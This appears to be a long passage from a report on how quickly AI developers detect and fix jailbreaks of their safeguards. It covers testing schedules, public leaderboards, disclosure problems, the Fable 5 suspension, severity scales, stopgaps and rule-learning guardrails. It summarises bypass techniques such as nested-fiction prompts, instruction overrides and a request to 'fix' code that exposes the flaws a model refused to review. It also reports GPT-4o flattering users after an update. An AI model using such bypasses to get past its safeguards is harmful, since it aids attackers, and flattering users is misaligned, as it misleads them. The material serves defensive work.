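As with releases, the average wait for the next run is half the interval, so daily runs add half a day to the delay and monthly runs add 15 days. The team should also run the test after any change to the model, the classifier, the policy or a threshold, since a change to one part can expose a weakness in another.

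Timm and colleagues reduced the cost of a large test by running it in stages. Trying all 1,500 of their attack combinations on all 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Instead, they tried each combination on a small sample and continued only with those that did well. The complete test used several hundred thousand prompts, according to FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A team running daily tests can do the same, using its full set of harmful requests only for attacks that show some success on a small sample.

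An automated judge has to read most of the answers, and its error rate can vary by subject. The judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. A team with a similar judge would miss a larger share of jailbreaks in biology, where a miss could matter most, so people should read some of the biology answers that the judge passed as safe.

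### Why a fixed test set goes stale

A team that keeps the same test prompts for a year will usually see its score improve, even if the safeguard has become no better at stopping new attacks. Developers may train on the prompts, on purpose or because the prompts have spread across the internet. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this. A fixed set also can't include techniques invented after its release. Ming and colleagues criticize the standard guardrail benchmarks for this, and published nine test sets for the new threats that Sangfor encountered.

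Unlike a stored list of prompts, real attackers also adapt to the defender's replies, as the attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* do. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when the researchers counted only the first attempt in each of 21 scenarios, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Repetition could explain much of the increase, since 15 independent attempts at 1% each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Either way, a team that tries each stored attack only once will greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

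Red-teaming competitions are a good source of replacement prompts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, analysed one and found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A team with room for only 100 new prompts should therefore choose attacks that have beaten the most robust models. NIST also recommends competitions because many models now resist known, fixed attacks, which makes the models hard to assess with a benchmark.

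Old attacks still belong in the test set because they show whether an update has reopened a weakness. The team wants a perfect score on them, but that score isn't evidence of how well the safeguard handles new attacks.

### What public trackers measure

Two public trackers let outsiders compare safeguards without relying on the developers' own tests. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate is $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found no universal jailbreak for the latter two, so their figure is a statistical lower limit. Grok 4.5's lowest estimate for any area was $24, for cybersecurity. These are the costs of a random search with FAR.AI's own tools, so a skilled attacker might pay less.

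Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Its tests cover 54 models and include single messages and longer conversations.

| Model, released November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In the November contest, where people chose their own attacks, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two trackers can rank the same models differently. A model that occasionally fails against many unrelated attacks would have a high break rate per attempt, but FAR.AI might find no single attack that works reliably against it.

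Neither kind of figure measures adaptation lag. Both organizations add results as developers release new models, so a falling break rate shows that a newer model resists attacks better, but not how long its developer took to fix any particular weakness. To measure that, a tracker would have to send the developer an attack, record the date, and try rewordings of it every week until they stopped working.

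### Disclosure and unanswered reports

When an outsider finds an attack, the delay includes the time the finder takes to report it and the time the company takes to read the report. Either can take longer than the engineering work.

One finding may also have to reach several companies. In June 2024, *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) described a method Microsoft had discovered for overriding a developer's standing instructions to a model. The method could affect various large and small language models, and each company with a vulnerable product had its own delay in responding. Publishing such a description informs companies the finder hasn't contacted, but it also informs attackers.

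In July 2026, a researcher came across what appeared to be a universal jailbreak during other safety work and chose to withhold it. Withholding the prompt stops people from copying it, but also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. A developer can fix the weakness only after receiving the prompt privately or finding it independently.

Private disclosure can work well. FAR.AI reports in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that its researchers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. For the 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues sent the full transcripts of successful attacks to the affected companies and published only shortened versions.

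Some independent researchers describe a different experience. The December 2026 complaint against Anthropic concerns a jailbreak called Inception, which uses nested fictional scenarios. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, had described it publicly in April 2025. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". The site says he tried Inception again shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and it worked with the same prompts. It links to an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the news site AInauten names the researcher in that article as Dave Kuszmar.

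This is the researcher's version of events, told second-hand. If it is accurate, Anthropic may have closed the report without a fix, or a later model may have undone the fix. A test set that included the reported prompts would have exposed either problem. A team should mark a report "resolved" only when rewordings of the attack fail too, and reopen it if they start to work again.

Clawdbytes (2026) relays a similar but less well-supported complaint from May. A researcher said they had spent 94 days reporting a flaw in Claude and received only two templated replies, both of which treated the findings as feedback rather than security problems. Claude Opus 4.7 then came out with the flaw still present, according to the researcher. The company may have disagreed about how serious the flaw was, but without an explanation, someone who reports a flaw can't tell whether the company disagreed or ignored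 the report.

Little's law can be used to estimate how many threats go unaddressed because reports sit unread. Suppose a fifth of the 0.25 new threats a day in the Sangfor example came to light only through outside reports, and each report waited 94 days to be read. An average of 0.05 × 94 = 4.7 threats would then be waiting in the inbox, about as many as a monthly release schedule leaves open. Assigning someone to read and reproduce reports within two days would reduce that number to 0.1, without any change to the safeguard or its release schedule.

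## Deciding which failures cannot wait for the next update

Once a team has confirmed a failure, it can leave the fix to the next scheduled release, apply a stopgap, release an unscheduled update, or withdraw the system. The choice depends on how much harm each day of delay does and on the drawbacks of the quicker options.

### Comparing the options

The phishing jailbreak in the earlier example causes about $544 of harm a day from 100 attempts. Suppose an unscheduled release costs $5,000 in extra staff time. It pays for itself only if it delivers the fix more than about nine days early (5,000 / 544 ≈ 9.2). A team whose next release is three weeks away should release early, while a team whose next release is on Friday should wait.

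A stopgap needs a similar comparison. Suppose a pattern rule stops 80% of the attempts, which prevents $435 of harm a day, but also blocks 2,000 harmless requests a day. If the team counts each blocked harmless request as a 10-cent loss, the rule costs $200 a day and is worth keeping. If it blocked 5,000 a day, it would cost $500, more than the harm it prevents. The 10 cents is a guess, but without a figure the team can't tell when a rule has become too broad.

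Withdrawing a system blocks every harmless request, so one day offline affects as many of them as 100 days of a rule that wrongly blocks 1%. Withdrawal makes sense when no stopgap works well enough and even a few more successful attacks would be unacceptable. A team can block fewer harmless requests by withdrawing only the affected part, such as answers on one subject, or file uploads if the attack depends on them.

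A team can also combine the options, for example by applying a stopgap today and a trained fix in the next release. If it waits, it should keep counting attempts. If the phishing jailbreak spread and attempts rose to 1,000 a day, the harm would reach $5,440 a day, and an unscheduled release would pay for itself within a day.

### When reacting afterwards is enough

These comparisons assume that a team can let some attacks succeed and fix the weakness afterwards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) defend that approach in *Rapid Response*. They point out that people have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release, and propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind. In their experiments, blocking a kind of attack took as little as one example of it.

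They also explain when the approach is likely to work. If each successful attack does little harm, the developer can fix the weakness before the damage adds up. If misuse takes a long series of exchanges, a fix can interrupt it. And if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to attackers', the developer will probably learn of a jailbreak before anyone exploits it.

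Phishing emails meet the first condition, since no single email does much damage. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

A fix interrupts an attacker only until the attacker finds another jailbreak. If finding one takes F hours and the developer takes L hours to fix it, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

L / (L + F).

The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives a realistic low value for F. According to its summary, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A search of 1,000 hours can serve as the high value. This may be too low for Fable 5, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal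 jailbreak.

| Time to find a new jailbreak | Share of time open, if each fix takes 2 days | Share of time open, if each fix takes 19 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 5% | 31% |

Cutting the delay from 19 days to 2 removes most of the access of an attacker who needs 1,000 hours to find a new jailbreak, but almost none of the access of one who needs only five. By this estimate, rapid response works well only when the safeguard is already hard to break, although Peng and colleagues present it as an alternative to building highly robust safeguards. The formula leaves out account bans, which reduce an attacker's access, and the practice of keeping several jailbreaks in reserve, which increases it.

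Some attackers are organized enough to keep looking for new jailbreaks after one is fixed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Troubleshooting takes repeated exchanges, so a fix could interrupt it, but the group would also have people ready to look for another jailbreak.

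### Whether well-meaning discoverers report what they find

Suppose 100 people are equally likely to be the first to find a jailbreak, and five of them are malicious. If the other 95 would all report it, there is a 5% chance that a malicious person finds it before the developer hears of it. If only 45 of them would report it, the chance rises to 5 in 50, or 10%. The risk therefore depends on how many discoverers successfully report a jailbreak, not just on how many mean well. More malicious people may also find it while the developer works on the fix.

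Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe several obstacles to reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but a researcher must first gain admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

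Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement and report it to other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for it. The company started this programme after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the cybersecurity programme is more open than the one for weapons because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Even in that work, he has found that companies dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them.

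These obstacles make early warning least reliable for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues suggest that warning could also come from people trying a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous. That would help against casual users, but a careful attacker could skip the trial or run it on another company's model.

### Harms that need only one success

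Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm. An attacker who has copied the missing step for building a weapon can still use it after the developer fixes the jailbreak or withdraws the system. In the 28-day example, the attack went unnoticed for 8 days, so even if the developer had withdrawn the system immediately on day 9, an attacker could still have used an answer given on day 3.

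The developer can't rule out that a single answer was enough to enable harm, because it usually can't tell what an anonymous user already knows. Such cases may be rare. Someone who learns one step in making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and will probably return with more questions, so a fix on the ninth day could still stop the misuse. But a user who already has everything else might not need to return.

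For these subjects, a team should treat rapid response as a backup. The main protection has to work against attacks that nobody has seen yet, for instance through a wide safety margin like Fable 5's. Once the team confirms a failure, it should block the whole subject before investigating. A few days without answers on pathogen biology would inconvenience researchers far less than withdrawing the entire model.

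### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely in June 2026, three days after launching it. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was open only to selected organizations for defensive work. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might gain the abilities that Anthropic had restricted to those organizations.

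| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By June 11 | Amazon researchers get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| June 12 | The government demands that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models, then issues an export-control order at 5:21 pm; Anthropic has both models offline by 10 pm |
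| June 14 | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| June 16 | The talks end with the order still in force |
| June 18 | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| June 26 | The government lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the first ten days from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Jassy raised the finding during a call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. The next day, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. The order that followed barred foreign nationals from using either model. Under US export rules, this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign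 employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes an account of the bypass from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused to review a piece of code for security problems, but it produced patches when the researchers simply asked it to fix the code. The model had to find a flaw before it could fix it, so an attacker could use the patches to locate the flaws.

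This made the bypass hard to block without also blocking ordinary programming. Moussouris wrote that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

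Moussouris was therefore wrong that no fix was possible, at least for the technique as reported, but right about the downside, since Anthropic acknowledged more false positives during routine coding. The company's permitted uses include debugging and fixing simple flaws, so some of the additional errors affect work it wants to allow. Anthropic didn't say how large the increase was or how the classifier handles rewordings of the technique.

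Outside testing doesn't establish how much the new classifier helped. Anthropic reports that the government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant both versions, we can learn little from this about the difference between them.

The suspension probably harmed users more than the false positives did. If the new classifier wrongly diverts an additional 1% of harmless requests to Opus 4.8, it would have to run for 1,900 days, or more than five years, at constant traffic to affect as many requests as 19 days without Fable 5. Users could still turn to Anthropic's other models during the suspension, so in both cases they lost access to the strongest model but not to AI help altogether. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost more. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the June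 26 decision restored Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies but left Fable 5 offline.

### The dispute over the order

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the recall disproportionate and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, partly because it took useful tools away from defenders.

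The government considered the bypass a serious security risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave its side of the dispute on June 13, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had promoted regulation of Mythos as a cyberweapon but now dismissed a bypass of the safeguards that kept Mythos from the public.

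Anthropic's tests are strong evidence about what the bypass added to attackers' existing capabilities. If an attacker could get the same result from another public model, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to prevent attacks. But the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. They don't show whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to find harder flaws in other code, which officials had reason to fear from a model related to Mythos.

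The government also had grounds for calling the bypass a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic's policy is to block automatic exploit generation, and Fable 5 had produced exploit code in one case. The company described the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, a description that fits the patches better than the exploit.

Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the bypass is harder to judge. No developer could design, train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so complying in that time required either a crude stopgap or withdrawing the model. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model rather than refused to work on a fix. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible.

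Other motives may have influenced the decision. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch. If these reports are right, fixing the jailbreak faster might not have ended the suspension much sooner.

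### How much of the delay was engineering

Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of that time went to engineering and how much to approval.

Several events suggest negotiation and approval took up a large part of it. The deal under discussion on June 18 included a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks, which was unrelated to training the classifier. That same day, an Anthropic executive said he was very confident that the models would return in the coming days, but Fable 5 did not return for another 13 days. After the suspension, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Anthropic also promised the government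 earlier access to new models and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic may also have started retraining later than June 12, since it initially called the order a misunderstanding and maintained that the bypass was minor. If the engineering took five days, which is within the range of Sangfor's manual process, about two weeks of the suspension went to other things, compared with only about five days if it took two weeks. The engineering probably overlapped with the other work, since Anthropic says it trained the classifier while working closely with the government.

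Readers could answer the question with a log of the six moments described earlier. The public record gives an exact date only for the last, July 1, and rough dates for detection and confirmation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse receive reports of jailbreaks and publish the time to fix for each model. For a case like this one, it should publish both the date the fix was ready and the date it went live, or the developer's engineering will look slower than it was.

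The case also shows why a team should record exposure separately from adaptation lag. The lag was at most 22 days, measured from Fable 5's launch to its return, but the public could use the technique for less than four of those days because the model was offline for the rest. Withdrawing a model shortens the exposure but not the lag, and the longer the lag, the longer users go without the model.

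### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

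A reviewer finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four criteria and adding up the scores. Anthropic's test results and Kahn's account are enough to roughly assess Amazon's technique on each criterion.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Probably none, since weaker models did the same |
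| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attack then takes | Moderate: a simple request, but some manual work afterwards |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High, especially after the press described it |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. Amazon's technique would therefore probably be CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that no fix is possible in the near term, as Moussouris believed of this technique.

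The rating of an unchanged jailbreak can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak is CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise, since publishing a technique makes it easier to discover. A team should rate its open jailbreaks again when a technique becomes public or a stronger model comes out.

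A drawback of adding the scores is that very different jailbreaks can get the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each criterion. The first might give a single expert a dangerous new ability, while the second is mild in every respect. Reviewers can raise the level of the first, but then the result depends on their judgement rather than on the scores.

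In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). By these criteria, Amazon's technique adds little capability and is narrow in scope, but is fairly easy to deploy. The Forum modelled its system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

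Neither scale alone would have ended the dispute over Fable 5, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain. But a shared scale would have focused the dispute on whether other public models could do the same thing, which the two sides could test. It would matter who ran the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but want an independent body to do the grading, because developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models.

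### From a severity level to a deadline

The criteria in both systems measure severity but don't set a response time. Anthropic's one commitment about timing is to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, but the commitment sets no deadline for finishing the mitigations. Anthropic's example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. When a single successful attack could cause the harm, waiting for evidence of that kind would be too late.

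Software security teams have dealt with the same gap between rating a flaw's severity and deciding how to respond. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems. One, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The other, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, leads a team through a series of questions to a decision. In its original version, the options were to defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, release it outside the schedule, or act immediately.

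A team can derive deadlines from the CJS levels by setting the same limit at every level on the total harm a jailbreak is allowed to do before it is fixed. If a jailbreak at one level does three times as much harm per day as one at the level below, the team has a third of the time to fix it. For example, if low-severity jailbreaks can wait up to 30 days, those one level higher can wait up to 10.

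| Level | Deadline if each level is 3 times as harmful | Deadline if each level is 5 times as harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CJS-1 (low) | 30 days | 30 days |
| CJS-2 (medium) | 10 days | 6 days |
| CJS-3 (high) | 3.3 days | 29 hours |
| CJS-4 (critical) | 27 hours | 6 hours |

Anthropic's draft doesn't specify the multiplier, but the response is similar in both columns. With monthly releases, a low-severity jailbreak can usually wait for the next one, while a medium-severity one often needs an unscheduled update. A high-severity jailbreak leaves about one to three days to respond, less than most of the retraining times reported so far. A critical one leaves about a day at most, so the team must apply a stopgap or withdraw the affected part of the system while it prepares a lasting fix.

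## Applying a stopgap without retraining

A layered update starts with the part of the safeguard the team can change fastest, then replaces that stopgap with a more lasting fix. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the new instructions helped in the meantime.

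A team usually can't stop a new jailbreak by restoring an older version, because the jailbreak probably works on that version too. The team can still follow a similar sequence of steps.

### Six steps, from fastest to slowest

The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from confirmation, for a team that has already built the controls.

| Step | Time to take effect | Coverage of reworded attacks | Effect on harmless users | When to remove it |
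| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict accounts or features | Under an hour | A feature block stops any wording that needs the feature; a ban stops only that account | A few accounts, or everyone who uses the feature | Feature: when a narrower step works. Ban: after a successful appeal |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | 1 to 4 hours | Good, if the system recognizes the subject | Weaker answers on the whole subject | When a narrower step works |
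| Add a pattern rule | 1 to 8 hours | Poor | Small, if the pattern is specific | When attackers get around it or another step makes it redundant |
| Move a threshold | 2 to 8 hours, mostly for checking | Good only for rewordings that score just below the old threshold | More blocked requests of every borderline kind | When a retrained classifier goes live |
| Add rules or examples that the classifier consults | About a day | Fair to good | Depends on how broad the rules are | When a retrained classifier has learned them |
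| Retrain | Days to weeks | Usually the best | Depends on the training data | It stays |

A team can skip steps. The early ones are mostly broad, and each narrower step lets the team remove a broader one.

Switching to a weaker model works best when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. Fable 5, for example, has a fallback like this for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions. For harmful tasks that almost any model can do, such as writing a phishing email, switching helps only if the jailbreak fails on the other model, so the team should test that first.

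Moving a threshold can't stop an attack that the classifier doesn't recognize. If the classical-Chinese request for explosives scores 0.1, a threshold low enough to catch it would block a large share of ordinary traffic. Even a slightly lower threshold blocks more borderline requests. With Fable 5's wide safety margin, for example, Anthropic partly blocks low-risk work such as testing encryption protocols and scanning publicly accessible systems. The team also has to choose the threshold again after retraining, because the scores can shift.

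The fifth step requires a classifier that reads text along with each request. Teams that control the main model have another option, between written rules and full retraining. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained prefix of 50 vectors, which the model processes like extra words before the user's request. Developers train the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the prefix contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, so a developer can send it to customers like a software patch. In tests on Llama 3, the prefix substantially reduced toxic output, while the plain instruction "Generate safe responses" helped only slightly. This suggests that changing the system prompt may be a weak stopgap, at least for small models. But the prefix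 method needs a safer model to imitate, and there may not be one for a new jailbreak.

A team also has to decide whether users can see the stopgap. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and so could be released quickly with few false positives. The company soon decided to show users when the safeguard had acted, and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a stopgap also prevents users from reporting false positives, because they don't know that a safeguard has changed their answer.

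### Fast rules and slow classifiers at Cisco

Swanda and colleagues designed Cisco's system around the difference in speed between pattern rules and retraining. Every night, a program collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and gives each threat a score from 0 to 5:

priority = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3,

where T rates the attack technique, M the models it affects, S the credibility of the source, and E the ease of carrying out the attack and building a defence. Take an attack with a T of 5, an M of 4 and an E of 5. Its priority is 4.8 if the source has a credibility of 5, but 3.8 if the source has a credibility of 2. Preprints get low credibility because they haven't gone through peer review, so a serious attack that first appears in one may wait behind a lesser attack from a trusted source. Trying the attack would be a better test of whether it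 works.

For each high-priority threat, a language model drafts a report and an analyst corrects it. The work then splits into two tracks, and on the fast one an analyst writes a pattern rule. The team runs the new set of rules over all its stored prompts and inspects the verdicts that changed. It then tests the rules with the rest of the guardrail and releases them to customers gradually. Testing with the rest of the guardrail is quick because the classifiers haven't changed, so the system can reuse their stored scores. The team also uses rules to correct false positives that are disrupting customers.

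On the slow track, the team adds the technique to a program that rewrites known harmful requests in the new style. This produces training examples before many real ones have appeared. The retrained classifier then goes through the longer staged release described earlier.

The framework describes in detail how a large vendor can run both tracks side by side. It says use by enterprise customers has validated the system, but it reports no response times, detection rates or false positive rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much time the fast track saves.

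Gradual release takes time, so a team in a hurry may be tempted to skip it. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* reports that the fix caused an error in an internal testing tool, so engineers turned the tool off everywhere at once. This caused a 25-minute outage that affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Turning something off can also cause failures, so a team should first try removing a rule on a small share of traffic.

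### How LiSA turns user reports into rules

A written rule, unlike a pattern rule, can cover the meaning of a request, but someone has to write it and decide when to trust it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates both tasks for guardrails on AI agents, systems that read private data and carry out actions. The guardrail is a language model that allows or refuses each action. It improves by consulting a memory of rules while its weights stay fixed.

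At the end of each day, a stronger model receives the mistakes users reported and the correct verdicts, and writes up to three broad rules. One rule from the experiments permits people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. The system merges broad rules with similar meanings.

Broad rules fail where similar cases need different verdicts, so the system groups similar past cases and, wherever a group contains both verdicts, writes narrow local rules listing the details that differ. In one group, mentioning that a friend had attended a lecture was acceptable if the lecture was a public talk, but not if it was a fringe group's event.

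For each new request, the system retrieves at most two broad rules and two local rules on similar subjects. Before deciding, the guardrail checks whether each rule applies. If the system finds no usable rule, the guardrail decides as it would without a memory.

The system uses a broad rule only after a confidence check. It counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). It then estimates the rule's true accuracy, starting from the assumption that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The reports turn this into a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c. The rule's confidence is the 5th percentile of that distribution, so there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is higher. The system uses the rule if its confidence is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the formula is

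confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.607 with five, so it needs five. With one contradiction, it needs seven. A simple accuracy measure would give the same perfect score to a rule with one supporting report and a rule with 20.

The check is looser in practice than it looks, because a new rule's starting count includes every report from that day with a matching verdict, whatever the subject. If users report eight wrongly refused requests and no other mistakes, a rule drawn from one of them can start with a support of eight and pass immediately. Counting only reports on the rule's own subject would be safer but slower, since a subject with one report every two days would need about ten days to produce a usable rule.

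### LiSA's results and its remaining lag

Kim and colleagues tested the system on three collections of labelled cases. Cases in PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ concern whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents. They simulated ten days with 50 requests a day for each privacy collection, and five days with 60 a day for AgentHarm. Each method learned only about its own mistakes. After each day, the researchers tested it on separate cases, 500 for each privacy collection and 116 for AgentHarm.

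The table shows the final F1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, averaged over the three collections and five runs. This version of F1 gives equal weight to refusing correctly and allowing correctly. In the last two columns, some of the reports had the wrong verdict.

| Method | What it stores | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail alone | Nothing | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
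| AGrail | A checklist | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse | Corrected cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | Broad and local rules, with a confidence check | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

Broad rules alone account for most of the gain when every report is right, but they also let a wrong report affect many later decisions. The comparison may favor LiSA somewhat, because Synapse and ReasoningBank were built for other tasks and Kim and colleagues had to adapt them.

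With accurate reports, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's F1 to 93.1, while removing the confidence check lowered it only to 95.9. With 20% of reports wrong, removing the confidence check lowered F1 from 91.7 to 85.4, so the check matters mostly when reports are unreliable. However, the check doesn't apply to local rules, and a single wrong report in a group of similar cases can be enough to create a local rule.

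The quality of the rule-writing model matters too. When Flash-Lite wrote the rules instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 fell from 96.2 to 91.5. The rule writer runs only when someone reports a mistake, so a team has little reason to use a smaller model.

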